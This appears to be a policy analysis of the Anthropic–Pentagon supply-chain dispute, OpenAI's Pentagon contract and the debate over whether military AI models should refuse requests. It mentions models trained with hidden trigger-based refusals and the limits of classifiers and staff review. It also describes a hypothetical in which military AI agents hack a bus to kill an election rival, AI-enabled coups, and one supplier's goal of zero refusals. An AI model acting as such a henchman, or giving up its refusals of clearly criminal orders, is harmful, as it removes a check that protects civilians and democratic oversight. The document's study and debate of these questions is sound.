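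The dispute was entirely about Anthropic's policy, not about what Claude refused. The court described the policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the system couldn't block anything. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to search Americans' phone records, the model might well have helped, and Anthropic would not have known. Deleting both bans from the contract would not necessarily have changed any of the model's answers.

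Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it did not, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

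The Pentagon made the designation formal on 3 March. Michael, who had written the memorandum justifying it, emailed Amodei the next morning about the latest draft contract and said "we are very close here".

### From written limits to hidden refusals

The laws on supply-chain risk exist mainly to keep sabotaged equipment and software out of government systems. The government therefore had to explain why a company that openly insisted on two contract terms might commit sabotage. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, although Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

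Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, found that Anthropic could not do what Michael feared, because once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone can use it. On these facts, Anthropic already satisfied the main demand Trump made of suppliers in June.

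The government then shifted its case to future versions of Claude. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic could secretly train its own moral and policy judgements into a model before delivering it. This concern relates much more directly to refusals, since an officer might find during a lawful operation that Claude would not plan a strike because Anthropic had secretly trained it to decline.

Such a hidden refusal is technically possible. Researchers have trained models that misbehave only when a request contains a particular trigger, and the Pentagon's tests could miss a refusal that worked the same way. But any supplier could train a model this way, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. Its only complaint specific to Anthropic was that it no longer trusted the company.

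Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the designation didn't meet the definition in the 2010 law Hegseth had used, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin wrote that a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also broken its own procedure, because its risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence.

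Michael's friendly email of 4 March counted against the government, as did its later work with Anthropic on Mythos, a powerful model for cybersecurity. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for telling contractors to end all business with Anthropic.

Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that commanders face when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". That uncertainty is a good reason to prefer another supplier but a weaker one for declaring Anthropic a security risk, since the Pentagon could have ended the contract instead, and Amodei had offered to help it do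 so.

### The second designation

Anthropic still faced restrictions after Lin's ruling because Hegseth had also excluded it under a separate law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that law go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which declined in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict.

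The court heard the case in May. Two of the three judges seemed as worried about AI models in general as about Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 3 June, the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision, and Anthropic filed a second petition, which the court joined to the first.

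On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Katsas said for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that Claude would not perform functions the Pentagon considers authorised and necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dispute had begun over a usage policy, but by then it was about what the model might refuse to do.

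The courts disagreed partly because they were applying laws with different wording. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product's design, whereas the 2010 law requires an adversary. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's objection that the majority's reading gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and argues that Congress's own words point to different threats.

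Under the majority's reasoning, the Pentagon can exclude a company because it reasonably fears that a future model will refuse authorised work, without showing that any current model has done so. Other suppliers might therefore reduce refusals without being asked, to keep their military business. They could better address the Pentagon's fear by disclosing the refusals they kept and letting it test for others, though the ruling doesn't guarantee that this would be enough.

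Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it on defence work. Contractors may still use it for other customers, and Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies from Trump's order. If Anthropic won on rehearing, the Pentagon would still not have to buy Claude again. Even Lin held that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI suppliers, so it could turn Anthropic down over the two bans or choose a competitor whose model refuses less.

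## What OpenAI's February 2026 agreement says about refusals

OpenAI has published several paragraphs of its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. They set out what the Pentagon may use the models for and don't mention refusals. OpenAI's right to supply models that decline some of those uses appears only in the company's description of the deal and in reports of what Sam Altman told employees.

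### The published terms

OpenAI announced the terms on 28 February, the day after the deal. The main clause lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes. OpenAI also announced three red lines, but the contract wording it published for each is narrower than the red line as announced.

| Red line as announced | Contract wording published on 28 February |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information |
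| No directing autonomous weapons | No independently directing them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over decisions that need a person's approval under the same rules |

The difference could matter a lot for weapons. The contract cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which does not require a person to approve every attack. If the Pentagon approved a drone that picks its own targets, using an OpenAI model to direct it would cross the red line as announced but might not breach the contract.

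OpenAI relies on other safeguards to close such gaps. The models run only in the cloud, so the Pentagon can't load them onto a drone or an aircraft. OpenAI operates the safety stack and says it keeps "full discretion" over it. The company also says it won't supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the Pentagon use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop", a phrase OpenAI doesn't explain. OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

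In this design, the contract permits a wide range of uses but doesn't guarantee that the system will answer every permitted request. The model and its classifiers stop some of those uses, and staff look for misuse that got through.

OpenAI says that, unlike it, other AI companies reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. The comparison is only partly fair to Anthropic, whose Claude Gov models refuse less when they handle classified information but can still refuse. The words "full discretion" come from OpenAI's description, not from the contract paragraphs it quotes. The signed text may contain something equivalent, perhaps in the oversight section that the Pentagon blacked out in P00004. Some of the safeguards were still plans. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* that OpenAI intended to build the technical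 systems for enforcing the red lines.

### What Altman told his employees

Altman discussed refusals at a staff meeting on 27 February, a few hours before he announced the deal. According to a person who was there and a written summary of the meeting, both cited in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026), he said the government would let OpenAI build its own safety stack and would not force OpenAI to make a model do a task the model had refused. OpenAI would also control which models it deployed and where.

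This is nearly the opposite of a contract that defines a model by how rarely it refuses. The account is second-hand, and Altman was describing terms the two sides had not yet announced. But he apparently repeated the point at another staff meeting on 3 March. Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript* reports that he told employees agencies could not force a model to perform a task it refuses.

Altman also told employees that they might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but "You don’t get to weigh in on that." Hegseth would have final operational control. NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions* adds that the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's expertise on how to apply the technology but did not want its opinions on whether a military action was a good idea. A refusal because the model can't do a task reliably fits that advisory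 role much better than a refusal because the task is wrong, even if the Pentagon had agreed to tolerate both.

Altman hoped OpenAI would have the best models, so that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", according to a transcript quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026). He expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to tell the Pentagon "We’ll do whatever you want".

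If Altman was right, OpenAI's refusals depend partly on its lead over competitors, because a right to refuse has less effect when the customer can take the same request to another company's model. Even if the government would not force OpenAI, as he assured, the Pentagon could still ask for fewer refusals, and OpenAI could agree. OpenAI says the Pentagon did ask, in the draft of P00003, and that the company declined.

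### A request about purchased phone locations

Suppose the Pentagon has bought a table of phone locations in one American city from a data broker. Each row gives a phone's advertising ID, a time and a position. An intelligence officer at a combatant command asks the model which phones were near a certain building every Friday, and where each of those phones is overnight. The table contains no names, but the overnight locations would give the owners' home addresses.

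The Pentagon has bought such data before. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) cites a 2021 New York Times report that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data and used it without a warrant. The Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's lawyers had approved the practice. Somebody on X asked Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, whether the contract would allow analysis of commercial data at scale. She replied that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this", which was evidently wrong, at least as the Pentagon reads the law.

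The officer could probably go ahead under the terms of 28 February. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Nolan that the government may lawfully buy such data and have AI analyse it, which can amount to mass surveillance. The contract restricted only the monitoring of "private information", which Axios pointed out left purchased location, browsing and financial data "up for grabs". Anthropic had asked for an explicit ban on collecting Americans' public information in bulk, but the Pentagon had refused.

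Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* reports OpenAI's reply to this criticism. A spokesperson said the military could use public information only for authorised national security missions, under strict oversight and privacy limits. That would rule out an officer who was merely curious, but not this officer if the Pentagon's lawyers had approved the mission, as they had for the Defense Intelligence Agency.

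On 2 March, OpenAI published two sentences added to the agreement. The first bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon accepts that this covers deliberate tracking, including tracking that uses "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". On an ordinary reading, the amendment forbids the officer's request. It is also broader in one respect than OpenAI's original red line, which covered only "mass" surveillance.

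But if the officer is looking for one foreign agent who visits the building, the Pentagon could argue that it isn't deliberately tracking the Americans in the table. US intelligence agencies have long treated information they pick up about Americans while watching foreigners as "incidental" and therefore lawful. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the word "intentional" was "the get out of jail free card".

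OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service. That should rule out use by the Defense Intelligence Agency, but a combatant command's intelligence staff may not count as an agency. The contract language that OpenAI quoted doesn't include the affirmation. OpenAI wrote that serving those agencies would need "a new agreement", but Altman wrote that it would need only a modification, which could take as little as a signature on a short form.

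At this stage, nobody at OpenAI has to see the request. The officer and the Pentagon's lawyers decide whether it is lawful. Outsiders can read the paragraphs OpenAI chose to publish but can't compare them with the signed text. Axios reported that the two sides had not yet formally signed the March language. The latest version described in The Intercept's stories about the released papers dates from 27 February.

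**The model and its classifiers.** The officer's request next reaches the software that OpenAI controls. A classifier checking the question and the table could detect from the positions that the phones are in the United States. It could not determine whether their owners are Americans or foreign visitors, where the table came from, or whether anyone had authorised the search.

OpenAI would therefore have to choose between blocking some legitimate requests and allowing some domestic surveillance. A classifier that blocked all analysis of phones in American cities would also stop a planner checking whether people had left a flood zone. If it allowed any request with a stated foreign intelligence purpose, the officer could get an answer just by claiming that purpose. The same question about phones in Tehran should get an answer, because OpenAI's red line covers only domestic surveillance. According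 to Goldman, staff at the 27 February meeting heard that surveillance abroad had been the hardest part of the deal for OpenAI's leaders.

If OpenAI has the discretion it describes, it could have blocked the officer's request even before the March amendment. The Pentagon could then have complained, with some justification, that the model was refusing work the contract allowed. The amendment doesn't mention refusals, but it gives OpenAI firmer grounds for refusing, because the company can now answer that the contract forbids the work.

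OpenAI decides how sensitive the classifier is, and it says it can run and update classifiers to "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. OpenAI has not published the classifier's rules or how many requests it blocks. A researcher could give the public ChatGPT an invented table and ask the same question, but the result might not hold for the version on the classified network.

**Staff review.** If the classifier only flags the request, a cleared OpenAI employee might look at it. OpenAI hasn't said who gets such alerts or whether its staff can read the Pentagon's prompts. The Pentagon has more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees, so reviewers could read only a tiny share of the prompts they might send.

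An employee who objected could propose a stricter classifier, raise the matter with the Pentagon, or ask OpenAI's managers to threaten to end the contract. The employee could not decide whether the search was legal. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 2026) leaves such decisions to government agencies and the official bodies that oversee them. The employee also could not freely warn the public, because the request would be classified. The former Pentagon official doubted that even a one-star general could raise an abuse without Hegseth moving the general to another job.

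Official overseers with the right clearances, such as inspectors general and congressional committees, may be able to check more. OpenAI has offered $5 million in training, technical support and credits to democratic oversight bodies. It also plans to test tools that let authorised reviewers examine the inputs and outputs behind a decision. With such records, an inspector could find out whether the officer got an answer, but only authorised officials would see the findings.

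### Who decides what is lawful

In September, The Intercept concluded that the deal as drafted allows any use the government deems legal. Much of the published wording supports this, since the main clause permits lawful uses and the restrictions mostly refer to laws and Pentagon policies. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, argued that the contract allows domestic surveillance because it cites Executive Order 12333, which lets agencies collect communications abroad that include Americans' messages.

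The Pentagon could also change its own policies. OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so a looser policy would not loosen the contract. Jain told Nolan that he saw nothing in the published text to stop later policy changes from affecting the contract. The text only partly supports OpenAI. It cites the January 2023 date of the weapons directive, but elsewhere it refers only to "applicable" directives and to whatever "Department policy" requires. A court could read those words to mean the policy in force on the day of use.

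Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that Mulligan had told him the contract doesn't cover intelligence agencies' work under Title 50, the part of US law that governs covert action and much intelligence gathering. That exclusion would help, but military units working under Title 10, which covers the armed forces, can do very similar analysis. The officer at the combatant command would probably work under Title 10 too.

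Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would call it "surveillance" if it used a model to build files on private citizens from government and commercial databases. Carson co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, so he isn't neutral, but the published contract language does leave "surveillance" undefined. Alan Rozenshtein, a former lawyer in the Justice Department's national security division, thought OpenAI might either know its red lines were fake or understand the contract differently from the Pentagon.

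Axios reported that when Altman was asked whether he worried about a later dispute over what was legal, he said he did and that the deal "clearly exposes us to some risk".

The critics are persuasive about the contract wording, although the March amendment answered much of their complaint about purchased data. Their argument applies less well to refusals. If OpenAI really controls the safety stack, a model can refuse a request even when the Pentagon's lawyers believe the contract allows it, so refusals matter most where the contract's wording is weakest.

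### Whether a minimal-refusal clause fits these terms

OpenAI describes refusals as a way of enforcing its red lines. In September, spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the company's tools support legitimate national security work "while refusing uses that cross the red lines we publicly announced". A clause that reduced every kind of refusal would weaken that protection.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Pentagon staff send a model 10,000 requests a day and 20 of them cross a red line. The model refuses those 20 and mistakenly refuses 300 permitted requests, so its refusal rate is 3.2%. Better training cuts the mistakes from 300 to 30, and the rate falls to 0.5%. To reach 0.3%, the supplier would have to let the model answer the 20 forbidden requests. Nearly all of the reduction comes from fixing mistakes, which doesn't affect the red lines, but a literally "minimal" refusal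 rate would also require answering the forbidden requests.

That literal reading is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's other statements. The company wrote in February that it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work, though this wording leaves it free to remove others. A binding definition of a Mission Model would also have let the Pentagon reject a model that refused too often, which would have limited OpenAI's "full discretion" and made Altman's assurance to his staff difficult to keep.

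The two could still be formally compatible, because the Pentagon's definition covers only the models and OpenAI could have left the blocking to its classifiers, though this would have removed one of two barriers. If the model refuses 80% of such requests and the classifiers block 90% of the rest, 2% get an answer. If the model refuses none and the classifiers still block 90%, 10% get an answer. A model can also ask the officer what the phone data is for before it answers, whereas a classifier usually just blocks a request or lets it through.

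The clause would cause much less trouble if it covered only over-refusals, for example by promising minimal refusals "of requests that this agreement permits". OpenAI could then reduce mistaken refusals without changing the red lines, if it tested whether the training had weakened other refusals. But OpenAI and the Pentagon would have to agree on what the agreement permits. On 1 March, the Pentagon could have called a refusal to analyse the purchased phone data an over-refusal and asked OpenAI to remove it, but under the March amendment the same refusal is probably correct.

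### ChatGPT on GenAI.mil

OpenAI has a separate arrangement with the Pentagon for unclassified work. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), published on 9 February, announced a custom ChatGPT for the Pentagon's AI platform. It describes safeguards in the model and the platform as "supporting all lawful uses", which could mean that the safeguards make lawful uses safer or that they never block one.

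OpenAI had spent months considering whether its employees would tolerate the deal, Semafor reported. Some employees wanted it, partly so that xAI's Grok would not gain an advantage. OpenAI accepted the clause on all lawful uses but kept ChatGPT's standard guardrails. It says it did much the same on the classified network later that month.

"Custom" seems to refer mainly to security. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a defence official explains that the Pentagon needed a version separate from the commercial one to handle sensitive but unclassified information. The service went live as ChatGPT Mil on 31 August, nearly two months later than an OpenAI official had predicted in June. The uses officials suggested are mostly paperwork, such as drafting transport requests and reconciling maintenance records. Officials from both OpenAI and the Pentagon said they didn't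 want the platform's models used for combat.

Refusals should therefore cause less friction on this service than on the classified network. But the phone data could also appear there, since data that anyone can buy need not be classified. OpenAI's announcement of the service doesn't quote any contract wording or mention any red lines, so it is unclear whether the March ban on tracking Americans applies.

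### Changes since March

DW reported that on 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI and six other companies to run their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". OpenAI's models were already available for military scenarios, and the new agreement extended them to everyday operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). Whether OpenAI's three February restrictions carried over is unclear from the Pentagon's phrase, but they probably did, because OpenAI restated them all in July and Evans told The Intercept in September that they were in the signed agreement.

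President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 may have had more effect on refusals than the agreement. It limits what a supplier may change after delivery, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that it can update its classifiers as it sees fit. If the Pentagon has to approve every update that blocks more requests, the only changes to blocking that OpenAI can make on its own are those that block fewer. OpenAI's later posts on national security don't address this conflict.

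OpenAI published broader principles in July. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applies them to the company's existing Pentagon work and calls the February restrictions "consistent" with them, but the principles are looser than the red lines as first announced. OpenAI now writes that targeting is "not categorically disallowed". Under the principles, a weapon may engage targets without a human decision each time if people have set limits on the kind of target, the area and the duration.

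The principles reject "unauthorized or unconstrained" domestic surveillance, so they might allow an authorised search of the phone data. They also rule out inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using those traits to disadvantage them. A model trained on the principles would therefore have some reason to refuse if the building the officer asked about were a mosque. The March contract wording is still stricter because it bars deliberate tracking of Americans even if nobody infers their religion.

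OpenAI also scaled back its claims about what it can check. In February, it said it could verify for itself that nobody crossed the red lines. In its July principles, it accepts that its view of highly sensitive work "may appropriately be limited" and calls for audit logs and misuse classifiers only where the risk warrants them. The refusals a model learned in training still work when nobody at OpenAI can see the request, so the red lines depend more on those refusals when OpenAI can see less.

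## Should a military model refuse? The arguments

People who want military models to refuse fewer requests tend to talk about a soldier who needs to know how a roadside bomb works, while those who want to keep refusals tend to talk about an order to commit a crime. Most people on both sides could probably agree that a model should help the soldier and refuse the criminal order. They disagree about the requests in between, and about whether a supplier can train a model to help the soldier without also training it to help with the crime.

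### Violence is part of the work

FitzGerald and colleagues, whose company sells military models, make the bluntest case for fewer refusals. Their stated goal for closed military models is zero refusals. They write that military action is inherently violent and that soldiers often have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. Suppliers train public models to be wary of these subjects because a stranger who asks about them may be planning an attack. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that a model "must not refuse to answer" a soldier's legitimate query.

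Hardly anyone disputes that a military model should answer legitimate requests, but zero refusals would mean answering illegitimate ones too. The researchers evidently accept that some requests aren't legitimate, because they had a model find and remove requests for illegal activities from one of their larger sets of questions. A model in use receives whatever its users type, without that filtering. If a supplier trained it to answer everything in a filtered set like this, it might never have seen a request it should decline.

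### A refusal in the middle of an operation

After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked the defence software company Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but it alarmed Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael wondered what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one" and left American forces at risk. When he told this story in March, the military was using Claude to help find targets in the war with Iran, so the possibility wasn't remote.

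Unpredictable refusals are the most dangerous kind in military use. If planners know that a model won't discuss a subject, they can give the work to somebody else. But a model may answer a question in rehearsal and then refuse it during a raid because a tired officer worded it differently.

Michael's remedy was to have several suppliers on the same terms, because he needed "redundancy". That would help if one company's service failed, but it would help less with refusals, since models from different companies often decline the same subjects. Testing the model on the unit's own requests before the operation would help more with refusals.

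A unit that can't continue without a model's answer is also in danger when the answer is wrong. After a refusal, the officer at least knows to look elsewhere, whereas a wrong grid reference may look exactly like a right one. This doesn't excuse needless refusals, but it suggests the Pentagon should worry at least as much about depending on a model.

### Who should decide how force is used

Michael also argued that it is "not democratic" for a company to add its own rules for the military. Congress passes laws and agencies decide how to carry them out, he told reporters in February, so a company that does this is taking over their job (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026).

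Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, extended the argument to rules as innocuous as "you cannot target innocent civilians," which still require someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. Luckey thinks elected leaders should make those decisions, because a company's rule would give a say to its executives, whom voters can't remove.

Both men were talking mainly about contract terms, but the argument is stronger against refusals that a company trains into its model. The Pentagon can read a contract before signing it, but it may not discover a trained refusal until an officer runs into it. Michael connected the argument to training in March, when he objected to models with a "policy bias" that comes from their maker's "constitution", as Semafor reported. He didn't want the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin to use such a model to design weapons for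 him. Anthropic uses a document called a constitution to train Claude's values.

The podcast host Rob Wiblin answered Luckey in March. He accepts that a government may reasonably prefer a supplier without such conditions, but argues that a democracy lets people decline work they oppose, and that forcing them to do it is typical of countries like North Korea. He adds that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome limits that would also bind a less scrupulous successor. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans preferred limits set by AI companies to unrestricted military use by almost two to one.

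The poll weakens Michael's claim to speak for the public, though it can't settle who should have the authority. Wiblin's main point defends a company that turns down a sale, but it is less help to one that has sold a model that then declines work the contract allows. The company could answer much of the democratic objection by telling the Pentagon before the sale what the model will refuse. Officials appointed by elected leaders would then be choosing those refusals when they bought the model.

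It also doesn't follow from the argument that a military model should never refuse. "We want guardrails," Michael said in February, so long as they were "tuned for military applications". He objected to a company making the final decision about what they are.

### What a model can know about an order

An officer might ask a model to plan a strike on a hospital. Such a strike is normally a war crime, but a hospital can lose its protection if enemy fighters attack from it and ignore a warning to stop. The officer may have watched this happen on drone footage, while the model has only the officer's request. The model could leave soldiers under fire by refusing or assist in a massacre by helping.

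The Military Law Task Force's *Illegal Orders FAQ* (2025), written for US service members who doubt their orders, warns that even a civilian lawyer with the right expertise is very unlikely to be able to say definitively whether a particular order is legal. A model with less information can hardly do better.

But a model that can't tell whether the strike is lawful also has no basis for assuming it is. It could ask whether anyone had warned the fighters, or write the plan so that nobody could approve it without answering that question. The model also lacks some of the context only because of how people set up the system, since the Pentagon could give it access to the rules of engagement and the relevant intelligence.

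A model doesn't need context to judge other requests. If an officer asks for a plan to kill prisoners so that his unit doesn't have to guard them, no further fact could make the killing lawful.

### The duty to disobey

US soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders. One example in the Pentagon's Law of War Manual is an order to fire on shipwrecked people. The duty matters because a commander who orders a crime needs other people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse.

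*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents should provide a similar check, and that agents in government should be loyal to their users only within the law and refuse to take illegal actions for them. It calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen".

In one of their stories, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. The agents learn that he will cross a bridge in Michigan in a self-driving bus. They hack the bus, imitating the coding style of foreign hackers, and steer it off the bridge. A human team might have refused, told a journalist or worried about prison. The agents can't go to prison, so punishment doesn't deter them directly, and any restraint has to come from their design.

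O'Keefe and colleagues also show how replacing an official with an AI agent can remove a victim's remedy. In their example, a prison warden withholds a prisoner's medicine as punishment, and the prisoner permanently loses some eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, but an AI agent isn't a "person" whom the civil rights law allows anyone to sue. The state may have immunity, and the medical staff aren't liable because the agent deceived them.

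These examples support refusals most strongly when a model replaces people. O'Keefe and colleagues write about future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. If a model only drafts a plan, the soldiers who carry it out still have their duty to disobey, and the model's refusal is an extra check. But models are becoming more like those agents. OpenAI's Astra already has much of the hacking ability that the agents in the bus story need.

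The human check is also weaker than the analogy implies. The Military Law Task Force tells service members that they obey or disobey any order "at your peril", because they could be punished for judging wrongly. Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026) argues that soldiers need a legally protected right to refuse orders that break the constitutional and international limits on force. *The duty to disobey (an order to conduct an unlawful nuclear strike)* reports that 9% of about 800 troops in a 2025 poll said they would "obey any order". It also reports that, of troops asked about an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69% said they would obey. These figures are second-hand, and troops may not act as they tell a pollster they would. If the figures are roughly right, a model that reliably refused clear crimes would be a stricter check than many commanders now face from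 their own troops. O'Keefe and colleagues would see that as an improvement, while Michael might call it another company veto.

Critics of law-following AI doubt that it can work. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that alignment research undermines the assumption that developers can build lasting legal compliance into a model. Experiments support this worry, since harmless further training weakened a model's refusals. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on a person's intent, which is hard to apply to a machine. It also warns that laws written for people may permit acts that become harmful at an AI system's speed and scale. For instance, a detective who checks which phones were near one building does limited harm, but a model could do the same for every building in the country.

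On intent, O'Keefe and colleagues provisionally suggest asking whether a human who did the same thing would probably be breaking the law. That test would work for the hacked bus, but not for acts that are legal for people and dangerous at scale, which would need new laws. Supporters of the idea are still fairly cautious. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "plausibly desirable".

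### Refusals as a barrier to coups

An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that loyal AI agents could weaken this protection by doing the work of people who might have refused. They cite *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power.

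A model with minimal refusals could be very useful to such a group. It might plan the arrest of legislators as readily as it would plan a supply route, and draft the orders and the public announcement. This would not be a malfunction, because the model would be doing what its users asked.

One objection is that a leader with control of the Pentagon could order a new version without the refusals or switch to a more compliant supplier. This is true, but retraining a model takes time, and a delay of a few weeks could defeat a coup. Retraining also involves engineers, any of whom might object or warn somebody.

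Deciding whom the model should obey is harder when people disagree about who is in charge. After a disputed election, two people might both claim to be commander in chief. A model that wrongly refused the real president would help people plotting to seize power. The model could avoid choosing between the two claimants by refusing to help anyone arrest legislators or seize ballots, but a lawful government might need to arrest a legislator who had joined the plot.

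Refusals also give some power to whoever trains the model. A company's leaders could in principle build a model that refuses the government at a moment of their choosing. Anyone who takes the risk of a coup seriously should therefore want people outside the company to inspect the model's refusals, and people outside the chain of command to know when someone removes them.

### Mistakes and secrecy

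Amodei defended Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons partly by arguing that models make mistakes. In a February statement quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that without proper oversight they could not be relied on to exercise the judgement of trained troops. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) likewise warned in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* that language models may not be ready for war because they produce false output.

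Models refuse requests based on the subject, though they can make mistakes on any subject. A model that won't rank targets can't rank them wrongly, but if it confuses two villages with similar names while sorting a table of coordinates, it will probably just return the wrong village. Refusals therefore prevent mistakes only on forbidden subjects, where they also prevent every correct answer. Refusing makes sense if the model is often wrong about targets and nobody can check its work in time. It makes less sense as models improve, so the Pentagon and its suppliers should reconsider it with each new model.

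The case for keeping refusals is stronger when outsiders can't see what happened. Users can publish dangerous advice from a public chatbot, but they generally can't do so on a classified network. Dorsey and colleagues add that AI systems influence targeting in ways that are hard to audit afterwards. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that testing before release doesn't make up for this lack of scrutiny, because the leading companies set most of their own safety standards and their tests leave out international law and military decision support.

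The courts may not help much either. In *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, a self-described "fairly hawkish" former CIA lawyer notes that a planned autonomous weapon would be hard to challenge before it had attacked anyone. A judge might rule that nobody had yet suffered a harm to sue over, or that questions of war belong to the elected branches.

A refusal works even if no inspector, journalist or judge ever learns of the request. But secrecy also hides bad refusals, because outsiders can't see whether a model stopped a war crime or delayed the evacuation of wounded soldiers. Records that an inspector general could read would help identify bad answers and bad refusals, but too late for the people already harmed.

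### Heidy Khlaaf's two claims

Heidy Khlaaf, a scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards". She also finds the idea of separate guardrails for national security worrying in itself.

Her reading is right if the Pentagon wanted to minimise refusals of every kind. The model would then lose its own defence against requests it should decline, though "no safeguards" would still be too strong if the supplier kept its classifiers and its reviews of suspicious use. She is wrong if the Pentagon only wanted to minimise over-refusals. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused nearly all of the Army veterans' questions, so a supplier could remove many refusals without removing any that protect civilians.

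The wording of the clause somewhat supports Khlaaf's reading, since it contains no exception for requests that a model should refuse. FitzGerald and colleagues' goal of zero refusals also shows that at least one military supplier is willing to try to eliminate them. But Michael's request for guardrails that suit military work supports the narrower meaning.

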